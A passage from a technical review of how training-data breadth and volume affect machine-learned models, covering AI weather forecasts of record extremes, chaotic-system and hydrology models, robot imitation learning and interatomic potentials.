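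To test translocation, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres and left Dubai's own records unchanged. The new version predicted only slightly more than 30 millimetres for the 2024 storm, although it still got the winds and pressures right and its global scores hardly changed. The original forecast therefore depended on training records of heavy rain elsewhere.

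However, capping the rain taught the model that storms of this kind never bring much more than 30 millimetres, whereas removing the storms would have given it no evidence of such a limit. The test therefore can't establish whether GraphCast would have extrapolated if it had no distant examples.

Distant examples do not guarantee an accurate forecast either. The five wettest storms of this kind from 2020 to 2023 each brought 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a storm that brought 126. This is partly because training on squared error blurs small, intense features whose exact position is hard to predict, and the blurring tends to grow with the length of the forecast. Sun and colleagues also picked these storms because they turned out to be the wettest, which may explain part of the shortfall.

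### Records in every grid cell

Single storms like Dubai's are a weak basis for general conclusions, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked at records on all land outside Antarctica. They counted a heat record whenever the temperature in a grid cell exceeded every ERA5 value for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and defined cold and wind records the same way. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can set records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

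They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days and places, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at nearly all forecast lengths, especially in the first few days.

The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records of every kind. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the event broke the record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The researchers got the same ranking for 2018, and when they scored HRES and the operational versions of two AI models against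 the same reference data.

### Why even a perfect forecast looks too mild

The pattern of errors has another possible explanation. Suppose a day's temperature, measured from the seasonal normal, is

y = m + e

where forecasters can work out m from the present state of the atmosphere but can't predict e. Let both follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 3 degrees for m and 1 degree for e. The best forecast is m.

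Now look only at days that turned out 10 degrees above normal. On most of these days e was positive, because a large positive surprise makes such an extreme more likely. The average forecast for them is

10 × 3²/(3² + 1²) = 9 degrees

which is 1 degree too low. For days 12 degrees above normal, it is 1.2 degrees too low. The shortfall grows linearly with the size of the event even though no better forecast is possible.

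| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Average error on days 10 degrees above normal | Typical error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, m | 1.00 | −1.0 | 1.38 |
| Best estimate plus 1 degree | 1.41 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One random possible outcome | 1.41 | −1.0 | 1.70 |

A forecaster who always adds a degree does worse overall but better on the extreme days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes this problem. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that extreme outcomes will seem under-predicted even when the forecast probabilities are reliable.

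In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues make a related argument against Zhang and colleagues. A model trained on squared error predicts the *conditional mean*, the average of the outcomes that could follow from the present state. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, it predicts 35. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 40. Wessel and colleagues say comparing the two mistakes a difference in the kind of forecast for a difference in quality.

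The table supports only part of this argument. Conditional means do look too mild on record days, but a single simulation drawn at random from the possible outcomes would have the same average shortfall and a larger typical error. The difference in forecast type therefore can't by itself explain why HRES did better. HRES may have had better information about those days, or it may tend to forecast temperatures that are too high. The AI models may also have had trouble extrapolating.

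HRES also differs from a random simulation. ECMWF runs an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was warmer than the ensemble's average in more than 80 percent of cases, whereas a random simulation would be warmer about half the time. One likely reason is that HRES had a finer grid than the ensemble, and the reference data came from the same fine-grid model.

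Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the forecaster's dilemma. They added a range of amounts to every forecast and counted the records each version caught and the false alarms it gave. This test would not penalize a forecast whose only fault was being too mild by a uniform amount, but GraphCast still did worse than HRES. They also compared the operational version of GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had predicted a record, so the outcome did not affect which cases were selected. HRES was again more accurate.

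### Ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

They judge forecasts of whether a record will occur mainly by the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. They average the score over all days, so false alarms count as well as misses. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's average is lower than the physics-based ensemble's. For forecasts three days ahead, it was 24 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 21 percent for WeatherGen.

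They also counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39 to 45 percent of records this way, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 percent and WeatherGen 11 to 21 percent. This count includes only observed records, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma in a way that the Brier score is not.

Wessel and colleagues removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses with a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed 9 to 16 percent of records. However, it predicted too many records, and only about 72 occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its skill score was 14 percent, still below those of the AI models. The uncorrected ensemble's high miss rate is therefore poor evidence that physics-based models can't produce record temperatures.

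The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The comparison above uses the operational analysis, on which the two AI models had received further training. Against ERA5, the AI models lost their clear lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, though by less. WeatherNext 2's skill score for records was 10 percent three days ahead and 19 percent three and a half days ahead.

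### Why the two studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts | Single forecasts from three models | Ensembles from two newer models |
| Physics-based forecast | One high-resolution run | Ensemble of 50 runs |
| Records | Heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 | Heat in 2022 |
| What a record has to exceed | All earlier values for that place and month | Earlier values for that place, month and hour |
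| Main measure | Size of the error when a record occurs | Accuracy of the forecast probabilities on all days |

Both findings can be correct because they concern different AI models and different physics-based forecasts. On record days, HRES had a much smaller error than the average of the ensemble Wessel and colleagues used for comparison.

The definition of a record matters too. If a place has reached 36 degrees on a July afternoon but never more than 25 at midnight, Wessel and colleagues would count a midnight reading of 27 as a record, but Zhang and colleagues would not. A model's training data would include many readings of 27 degrees at that place, although none at midnight.

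*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* covers 73 published comparisons, only a handful of which deal explicitly with record-breaking weather. It concludes that physics-based models still predict such weather better, but almost all the tests used single forecasts from models trained on squared error. The review also describes a cold front that crossed the High Plains of the United States in December 2022 and lowered the temperature by 13.8 degrees in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models did, but they did worse on the sharp temperature drop, which they did not reproduce.

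### Newer models still make cyclones too weak

Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. Unlike the networks in the removal experiment, these models had strong storms in their training data. The 2025 tests included the two Google models that Wessel and colleagues used. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. For WeatherGen, the figure was 78 percent.

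Both models still underestimated peak winds in short and medium-length forecasts, whereas ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. The two models produced too few strong storms, but they got the relationship between wind and pressure nearly right. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for WeatherGen, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

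The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the models' storms stayed close to ERA5 in strength even after further training on sharper data. Chalumeau and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. They also couldn't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form, because they chose storms that were known to have reached hurricane strength.

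### Local records and missing regimes

A temperature that breaks the record in one grid cell may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away. A global model uses the same parameters in many places, so it may have learned from similar weather elsewhere, as GraphCast did for Dubai. Good forecasts of local records therefore don't show that a model can predict conditions absent from its whole training set. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

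The removal experiment was a harder test because it deleted strong tropical cyclones from every ocean. The objections to the study of records don't explain the experiment's result, since all the networks had the same training objective, were tested on the same storms and used the same reference data. If averaging over possible outcomes had caused the weak forecasts, the networks trained with strong storms would have failed as well. On Category 1 and 2 storms, their forecasts were similar to those of the other networks, which suggests that they didn't score well just by predicting strong storms too readily.

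Today's models train on strong cyclones from every ocean, so the experiment doesn't show that they will fail to forecast the next record-breaking cyclone. It also doesn't show how a newer probabilistic model would perform if strong cyclones were removed from its training data. The experiment used FourCastNet, which gives single forecasts, and none of the studies of probabilistic models removed the strong storms and trained again.

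## More systems, places or settings at a fixed amount of data

Other researchers have used training sets of equal size, as in the cyclone experiment, to study the broader question of whether a model learns more from a few systems observed many times or from many systems observed a few times. A "system" here can be a set of equations, a river or a kitchen where a robot has to work.

### Why a test on new systems rewards breadth

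Suppose an engineer wants to predict the friction of pendulums in many different hallways. Friction varies from one pendulum to the next with variance τ², and each observation of it has noise variance σ². The engineer can make n observations and divides them evenly among k pendulums.

For a pendulum nobody has filmed, the best guess is the average of all the measurements. Its expected squared error is

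τ² + τ²/k + σ²/n.

The first term is the new pendulum's own difference from the average, which data from other pendulums can't remove. The second is the risk that the k pendulums were unusual as a group, which only sampling more pendulums reduces. The third is measurement noise, which depends on the total number of observations and not on how the engineer spreads them among the pendulums.

For a pendulum that is already in the training set, the engineer can combine its own observations with the average of all the pendulums. Let v = σ²k/n be the error from its own observations alone. The best combination gives the overall average a weight of B = v/(v + τ²), and its expected squared error is

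v × [1 − B(1 − 1/k)].

With τ² = 1, σ² = 100 and n = 10,000, the two errors move in opposite directions:

| Pendulums | Observations of each | Squared error on a new pendulum | Squared error on a pendulum in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Spreading a fixed number of observations over more pendulums halves the error on a new pendulum, and most of that gain comes from the first ten pendulums. It also makes the error on a pendulum already in the training data a hundred times larger.

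Data from other pendulums can still reduce the error on a familiar one if it adds to that pendulum's data instead of replacing it. If the engineer keeps 100 observations of one pendulum and adds 100 from each of 99 others, the error on the first falls from 1.00 to 0.51. But if each pendulum has 10,000 observations, adding the other 99 pendulums' data lowers the error only from 0.0100 to 0.0099.

### Twenty thousand chaotic systems

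A model can do better than the first term, τ², if it is given a short record of the new system before it predicts. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trains a network that takes 512 time steps from a chaotic system absent from its training data and forecasts the next 128 without further training.

Nature doesn't supply thousands of chaotic systems with known equations, so Lai and colleagues bred them. They started with 129 published systems, including the Lorenz system, picked pairs at random and slightly changed their parameters. They then let the first system of each pair drive the second:

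dx/dt = f_a(x)

dy/dt = κ_b f_b(y) + κ_a f_a(x)

where f_a and f_b are the two parents' rules and the factors κ bring them to a similar scale. They threw out offspring that came to rest, ran off to infinity or settled into a repeating cycle, and kept about 20,000 systems for training. For testing, they set aside 20 of the 129 founders with all their descendants, which gave about 9,300 systems unrelated to any single training system through those founders.

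They built eight training sets from these systems. One had about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each, the next about 10,000 with two, and so on down to about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each. A trajectory has 4,096 time steps, so every set contained roughly 80 million time steps. Each smaller collection of systems was a subset of the next larger one.

Lai and colleagues found that forecast error on the test systems fell clearly as the number of training systems rose. They call this a scaling law and stress that it differs from the usual kind, in which the total amount of data grows.

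Their explanation separates two things that trajectories can show about an attractor. One is how often the system visits each part of it, and every further trajectory refines that estimate. The other is the attractor's shape, such as how many holes it has and how trajectories wind around them. After a while, further trajectories add nothing new about the shape. For example, a second long run of the Lorenz system gives a better estimate of how much time it spends in each lobe, but it will never show a third lobe, which a different system might have.

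The comparison favoured new systems in one respect. Lai and colleagues describe choosing starting points approximately on each attractor, so the additional trajectories passed through largely the same states as the first. In the Duffing experiments of Norton and colleagues, the useful starting points were far from the attractors. The Panda result therefore provides little evidence about how useful such starting points are.

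The 20,000 systems are also less varied than their number suggests. Setting aside the 20 founders left 109, which can be paired as driver and driven system in only about 11,900 ways. So thousands of the training systems must share both parents with another system and differ from it only in their parameters.

### Where the gains level off

In *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design for a different task, filtering. Filtering means estimating a system's current state from the noisy observations so far, as a navigation system does with a ship's position. Their model, FilterFM, learns to do this for many systems at once.

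They took the trajectories from the Panda project, added random noise to make the observations, and trained the model from scratch on each of eight sets. The test used 8,219 trajectories from unseen systems. The errors below are in units of each variable's standard deviation:

| Training systems | Target trajectories per system | Total trajectories | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
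| 164 | 128 | 19,101 | 0.2624 | 0.3086 |
| 328 | 64 | 19,806 | 0.2417 | 0.2804 |
| 656 | 32 | 19,672 | 0.2270 | 0.2661 |
| 1,312 | 16 | 19,534 | 0.2174 | 0.2554 |
| 2,623 | 8 | 19,369 | 0.2102 | 0.2479 |
| 5,245 | 4 | 19,357 | 0.2050 | 0.2426 |
| 10,490 | 2 | 19,349 | 0.2051 | 0.2417 |
| 20,980 | 1 | 20,702 | 0.1996 | 0.2366 |

With N training systems, the curves that Fan and colleagues fitted to these results are

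median error = 0.1961 + 1.0957/N^0.5496

mean error = 0.2346 + 1.7555/N^0.6227.

Each has a floor that more systems can't lower, like the τ² in the pendulum example, although here part of the floor probably comes from the noise in the observations. On the median curve, doubling the number of systems from 164 to 328 reduces the error by 0.021, but doubling it from 20,980 would reduce the error by only about 0.0015.

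The curves fit closely, but the exact floor is uncertain because three adjustable numbers were fitted to only eight points. The measured median didn't improve between 5,245 and 10,490 systems, then dropped by 0.0055 at the next doubling, more than twice the drop the curve predicts. The last training set also had 7 percent more trajectories than the one before, which probably explains a small part of the drop.

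Fan and colleagues also held the number of systems at 20,471 and raised the limit on trajectories per system in steps from 1 to 16, which increased the total from 20,471 to 301,873 trajectories. Averaged over three training runs, the median error fell by 9 percent and the mean error by 7 percent. In comparison, increasing the number of systems 128-fold at a nearly constant data volume had cut the median error by 24 percent.

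Adding new systems may not always help more than adding data from existing ones. With about 20,000 systems already in the training set, a second trajectory from each lowered the median error by 3.4 percent, whereas the last doubling of systems at constant volume had lowered it by 2.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different collections of trajectories and summarized the errors differently, but it suggests that volume becomes relatively more useful once the training set is broad.

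Forecasting may be different. In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained another forecasting model on the Panda systems. Adding systems improved the model substantially, while adding trajectories from the same systems brought no significant improvement. It is less clear what they held fixed when they added systems. It was the total number of time steps according to the text, but the number of trajectories per system according to the plot's caption, in which case volume grew along with diversity.

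### Many rivers or one

This matters in hydrology because a single river's record may contain only a few large floods. Hydrologists usually model a *catchment*, the land that drains to one point on a river, and predict the flow at that point from the weather of the past months. A common model is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that carries a set of numbers from day to day. These numbers can represent conditions such as snow and soil moisture.

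The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average flow.

An early study by Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, used 531 catchments in the United States. They tested LSTMs only on catchments that had supplied no training data, and the median score was 0.69. A conventional model calibrated on 15 years of data from each test catchment scored 0.64. For the LSTMs, data from hundreds of other rivers more than made up for having none from the test river, at least compared with this conventional model.

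Gauch, Mai and Lin (2021) varied the number of catchments and the number of years separately in *The proper care and feeding of CAMELS*, which uses the collection that contains the 531 catchments. They compared LSTMs with models built from decision trees. The two were about equally accurate on small training sets, but the LSTMs became more accurate than the tree models as the data grew. How much a model gains from breadth therefore depends partly on the kind of model.

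Fang, Kifer and colleagues (2022) came closer to holding volume fixed in *The Data Synergy Effects of Time-Series Deep Learning Models in Hydrology*. They found that a moderately varied training set gave better results than a uniform one of similar size. Hydrologists have traditionally used more uniform sets, sorting catchments into similar groups and modelling each group separately.

In *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024), Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues complain that most studies still train on just one basin. They show that LSTMs trained on many basins do better than an LSTM trained on one, even when tested on that one basin.

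That last result differs from the pendulum table, where breadth ruined the predictions for a familiar system, because the hydrologists kept all the data from the first catchment when they added the others. Their situation is like that of the engineer who has 100 observations of one pendulum and can also learn from 99 other pendulums. A few decades of daily flow may include many ordinary days but few floods.

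Other catchments can also raise the highest flood that an LSTM is able to predict. Its output is typically a weighted sum

y = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

in which every h lies between −1 and 1. However much rain falls, y can never exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + …, and training has no reason to push this ceiling far above the flows in the data. Hydrologists express flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment, so a violent flood on one river can raise the ceiling for the others.

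Training on many catchments doesn't guarantee a high enough ceiling on predicted flow, though. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained an LSTM on 196 Swiss catchments and fed it artificial rainstorms of increasing intensity. They calculated a ceiling of 73 millimetres a day, well below the highest flow of 183 millimetres a day in the training data. As the storms grew, the model also predicted that a shrinking share of the rain would become flow, which makes little physical sense. They report that a larger and more varied training set can reduce the problem but may not solve it.

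In an earlier, more encouraging test, *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022) found that LSTMs stayed relatively accurate on extreme floods, compared with two conventional models, even when the training period contained no such floods. Both findings can be true, because a flood that is extreme for one river may be within the range of another's ordinary flows. The artificial storms tested the model on conditions beyond those in the training data from any of the rivers.

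### Kitchens, cups and demonstrations

Robots often learn by imitation. People perform a task many times, and a network called a *policy* learns to turn camera images into movements. The policy predicts the action the robot should take next rather than how the world will change, so it isn't a learned dynamical model. But whoever collects the demonstrations faces the same choice between repeating them in one kitchen and moving to another.

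The best-known experiment is in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 attempts by real robots, according to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large video dataset for robot training.

Performance in new places, with new objects, roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training set. In a water-pouring task with one object per environment, the score rose from 0.14 with one environment to 0.74 with sixteen, where 1 is perfect. If the shortfall follows a power law between those two points, it is

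1 − score = 0.86/N^0.43

so each doubling of the number of environments removes about a quarter of the remaining shortfall. Once there were sixteen environments, using four objects in each instead of one made no difference (0.73 against 0.74).

The benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off much sooner. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs of environment and object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair in each case. A collector who already has 400 demonstrations from 8 pairs should therefore collect the next ones in new places. The total number of demonstrations was also a poor predictor of performance. When Lin and colleagues tried to fit a power law to it, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.79 on the two tasks.

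A policy trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each, succeeded about 90 percent of the time with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that four people collected enough data for two such tasks in one afternoon. It also says that controlled studies of this kind remain rare in robotics.

*HubEgo-100K*, one of the few other studies of this kind, held the number of distinct training samples fixed and drew them from 3 to 104 locations. It reports that performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes.

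Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026), in *EgoVerse*, controlled the volume more tightly, using recordings of people instead of robots. One laboratory recorded 16 people in 16 scenes, and the team trained networks to predict the hand movements. They fixed the total recording time and varied who and what it contained:

| Total recording time | What varied | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, in one scene | 1 to 16 people | A new person in the same scene |
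| 8 hours, across 8 scenes | 4 to 12 people | New people in the same scenes |
| 4 hours | 4 to 8 scenes, with 4 or 8 people | New people in new scenes |

Training on more people improved the network's predictions for people it hadn't seen, and training on more scenes improved them for new scenes. When both varied, adding people helped less as the number of scenes grew. In another test with the same people throughout, recording for longer in each scene soon brought diminishing returns, while adding new scenes kept helping.

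Punamiya and colleagues measured only how closely the predicted movements matched recorded human ones. They point out that nobody has yet checked whether these particular gains carry over to a robot doing the task.

### When different demonstrators get in the way

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that more variety is always better. They looked separately at the variety of tasks, robots and demonstrators in the data used for a policy's initial training.

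The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task when the robot later had to learn something new. Policies trained on good data from a single kind of robot transferred efficiently to other kinds, so a variety of robots was not necessary. With additional data from the new robot, these policies also improved faster than policies trained on several kinds.

Differences between demonstrators could harm performance, mainly because people move at different speeds. If one person reaches for a cup at 10 centimetres a second and another at 30, and the camera image looks the same, a network trained on squared error will move at 20, which neither person did. More sophisticated networks can represent both speeds, but they still have to use data and capacity to learn a difference that is irrelevant to picking up the cup. When Shi and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in the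 training data, performance improved by 15 percent, which they equate to having 2.5 times as much initial training data.

The people in *EgoVerse* also differed in their timing and movements, but there the variety helped. The results disagree at least partly because the tests differed. Punamiya and colleagues tested how well the network predicted a new person's movements, so it had to learn the range of ways people move. A robot only has to complete the task, and one consistent way of doing it is enough.

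In robotics, *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that more varied paths of motion in the demonstrations help a policy up to a point and then hurt it. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) cites evidence that collecting more demonstrations can add redundant or harmful examples, even if all of them complete the task.

### Accuracy on a system already in the training set

Nearly all the fixed-volume experiments tested their models on something new, such as unseen equations, homes or people. In such tests, the number of systems in the training set acts much like the sample size in an ordinary statistical problem, and a thousand frames from one kitchen help little more than a hundred. The experiments offer less guidance to someone who wants to predict how one turbine will behave using data from that same turbine.

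The closest evidence from FilterFM is a comparison on 14 known systems. Fan and colleagues trained one model on 480 trajectories from each system, plus thousands from other systems. Most of the other learned filters were each trained on a single system, using the same 480 trajectories. FilterFM was the most accurate on 13 of the 14 systems, and its average error was 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the runner-up. A conventional filter that used the true equations was slightly better on the remaining system, a double pendulum.

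Training on many systems evidently did not prevent FilterFM from being accurate on familiar ones. But it had 15,120 training trajectories, more than 30 times as many as each model trained on a single system, and a different design. A comparison at fixed volume would need a version of FilterFM trained on 15,120 trajectories from one system. The pendulum example suggests that this version would be more accurate on that system than the one trained on many.

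More trajectories from a single system can also help after the model has learned the attractor's shape. *Modelisation of chaotic systems with a latent Stochastic Differential Equation* (2026) describes a model that predicts a range of possible futures, and tests it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unstable flame front. Training on five trajectories was enough to reproduce the attractor's shape, and did so slightly better than training on ten. But the model trained on five greatly underestimated its uncertainty. Its ranges of plus or minus three standard deviations contained the true value only 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the model trained on ten.

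This fits the distinction Lai and colleagues draw between an attractor's shape and how often the system visits each part of it. A user who needs reliable probabilities for one known system may still need more trajectories from it long after those trajectories have stopped helping with new systems.

Data that match the target system can determine whether broader data help. Another experiment in *EgoVerse* kept the robot's own demonstrations fixed and added recordings of people doing the same tasks. Neither eight hours of varied recordings from other laboratories nor recordings made with the robot's own objects and surroundings helped the robot much on their own. When the training set included two hours of recordings that matched the robot's setting, the varied recordings helped, and eight hours of them helped more than two.

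## When a handful of observations is enough, and when added data does harm

In the cubic example, one distant reading was as informative as billions of common ones because the experimenter already had the right formula and was missing little more than one number. Materials scientists have found a similar case in models of the forces between atoms.

### Potentials that are too soft

To simulate a material, researchers need the force on every atom at every time step. They can calculate it with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but DFT is too slow for large systems or long simulations. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a model trained on DFT results to predict the energy and forces of any arrangement of atoms, or *configuration*. It adds up a contribution from each atom,

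E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N

where each contribution depends on which other atoms are nearby and where they are. The force on an atom is the rate at which E falls as that atom moves. Combined with Newton's laws, the potential becomes a learned dynamical model.

Stable crystals sit at low points in energy, like a ball at the bottom of a hollow. "Universal" potentials, which cover most of the periodic table, have been trained mostly on the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. Its configurations come largely from calculations that let a crystal settle into its lowest-energy shape, so most are close to equilibrium. An atom that jumps from one site to another passes through high-energy states that these data hardly cover.

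Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. All three tended to underpredict energies and forces, as if the atoms were joined by springs that were too weak. Deng and colleagues call this *softening*.

| Test | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
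| Surface energies | 147 surfaces | Almost all too low |
| Highest vibration frequency | 229 materials | Too low in more than 90% |
| Energy barriers for moving magnesium ions | 470 paths | Mostly too low, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 eV |
| Forces in high-energy states | 1,000 compounds, 10 configurations each | Too weak in more than 90% of compounds |

Errors of this size matter because the rate at which atoms cross a barrier is roughly proportional to exp(−barrier/kT), where kT is about 0.026 eV at room temperature. A barrier that is 0.30 eV too low makes the simulated atoms jump about 100,000 times too often.

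### Repairing the softening with one configuration

If a potential's errors were purely random, a plot of its forces against the DFT forces would scatter around a line of slope 1. For high-energy configurations of the compound Li₂B₃PO₈, CHGNet's slope was 0.859. Deng and colleagues therefore multiplied its energy by a single adjustable number c, which multiplies every force by c as well. They kept all the other parameters fixed and trained c on one high-energy configuration. They then tested the result on 100 other configurations of the same compound:

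| Version of CHGNet | Slope | Average force error (eV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.859 | 0.190 |
| One configuration, only c adjusted | 0.965 | 0.166 |
| Slope corrected exactly to 1 | 1 | 0.162 |
| Ten configurations, all parameters adjusted | – | 0.125 |

The slopes imply that c was about 0.965/0.859 = 1.12. One configuration removed three quarters of the softening but only 13 percent of the force error. Even an exact correction would have removed only 15 percent of the force error, because most of that error did not come from a shared scale factor. Reducing the error further took more configurations and more adjustable parameters.

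"One configuration" also contains three force components for every atom, though in principle a single component is enough to determine c.

The repair worked because CHGNet already predicted the pattern of the forces roughly correctly. Deng and colleagues found that potentials trained from scratch needed far more data to reach the same accuracy. Their test doesn't show that the factor for one compound would work for another, or that the corrected model remained accurate near equilibrium. The vibration test suggests that it may have remained accurate there, because those frequencies depend on the forces near equilibrium and were also too low.

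Deng and colleagues attribute softening to the shortage of high-energy configurations in the training data. But MACE-MP-0, which has 11 times as many parameters as CHGNet, softened less after training on the same dataset, so the model's size or design seems to matter too.

### When a biased model collects its own data

Researchers often gather data for fine-tuning by running a simulation with the universal potential and recalculating some of its configurations with DFT. This corrects the energies and forces, but the configurations still come from the biased potential. In a simple classical model, the spread in a bond's length is inversely proportional to the square root of its stiffness, so a potential with 0.859 times the true stiffness would produce a spread about 8 percent too wide.

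Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, studied this with a version of MACE-MP-0 and a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid, cobalt and lithium. In one method, they ran five simulations with the original potential, from five starting configurations, and fine-tuned it once on the pooled data. In the other, they followed a single simulation and fine-tuned the potential after every nanosecond, so that each new stretch of data came from an improved model. Both methods used up to 50 configurations from five nanoseconds of simulation. On 22 separate test configurations, the typical energy errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, were:

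| Configurations used | Data from the original potential only | Data from repeatedly improved potentials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 31 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The first ten configurations halved the error with both methods. After that, more data from the original potential helped little, while 11 configurations from an improved potential reduced the error by another 40 percent. The force errors were nearly the same for both methods, so a test of forces alone would not have shown the difference.

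When Wong and Yang ran each final model for eight nanoseconds, the one trained only on the original potential's data produced false chemical reactions, in which hydrogen atoms left oxygen and bonded to chlorine. The other model produced none. The failed model's data came from five independent starting points instead of one and were more scattered, but they still didn't represent the configurations that occur in an accurate simulation. This was a small test, with one final model from each method.

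Developers have also built much larger training sets, with many more configurations away from equilibrium. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, list about 17 million configurations for MatterSim and 118 million for a model trained on the OMat24 dataset. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 used 1.58 million. According to Deng and colleagues, another potential, GNoME, softened markedly when trained on M3GNet's dataset and less, but still noticeably, when trained on 89 million configurations. Volume and diversity both grew in that comparison, so it doesn't separate their effects. Later versions of MACE-MP-0 also correct specific faults, including some in how it models vibrations. A one-number repair would probably help these newer models less, and users can check by measuring the slope for their own material.

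### How many unknowns are missing

A few observations are enough when the model is missing only a few numbers and already has the rest right. Suppose a model's error in a rare regime is

error = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + c_qφ_q(x) + remainder

where the patterns φ are known and the q numbers c are not. In the repair of CHGNet, q was 1 and the pattern was the predicted force itself. If someone fits the c's by least squares to n independent observations that represent the regime well, uncertainty in the c's adds about

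σ²q/n

to the average squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise and the remainder together. With one unknown and 30 observations, the extra error is about 3 percent of σ². With 100 unknowns, the same precision takes 3,000 observations, and 30 cannot even determine all the unknowns. More observations never remove the remainder, which is why adjusting c alone could not bring CHGNet's force error below about 0.162.

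The observations also have to be sensitive to the missing numbers, unlike the record in which the spring between two pendulums never stretched.

A rare regime with rich dynamics of its own may have many unknowns. As a simple illustration, suppose it contains q kinds of behaviour, all equally common and unrelated, and the model has to see each at least once. The average number of independent observations this takes is

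q × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/q)

which is 1 for one kind of behaviour, 29 for ten and 519 for a hundred. A strong tropical cyclone involves interacting winds, heat and moisture, and nothing suggests that a single scale factor would have repaired the networks that had never seen one.

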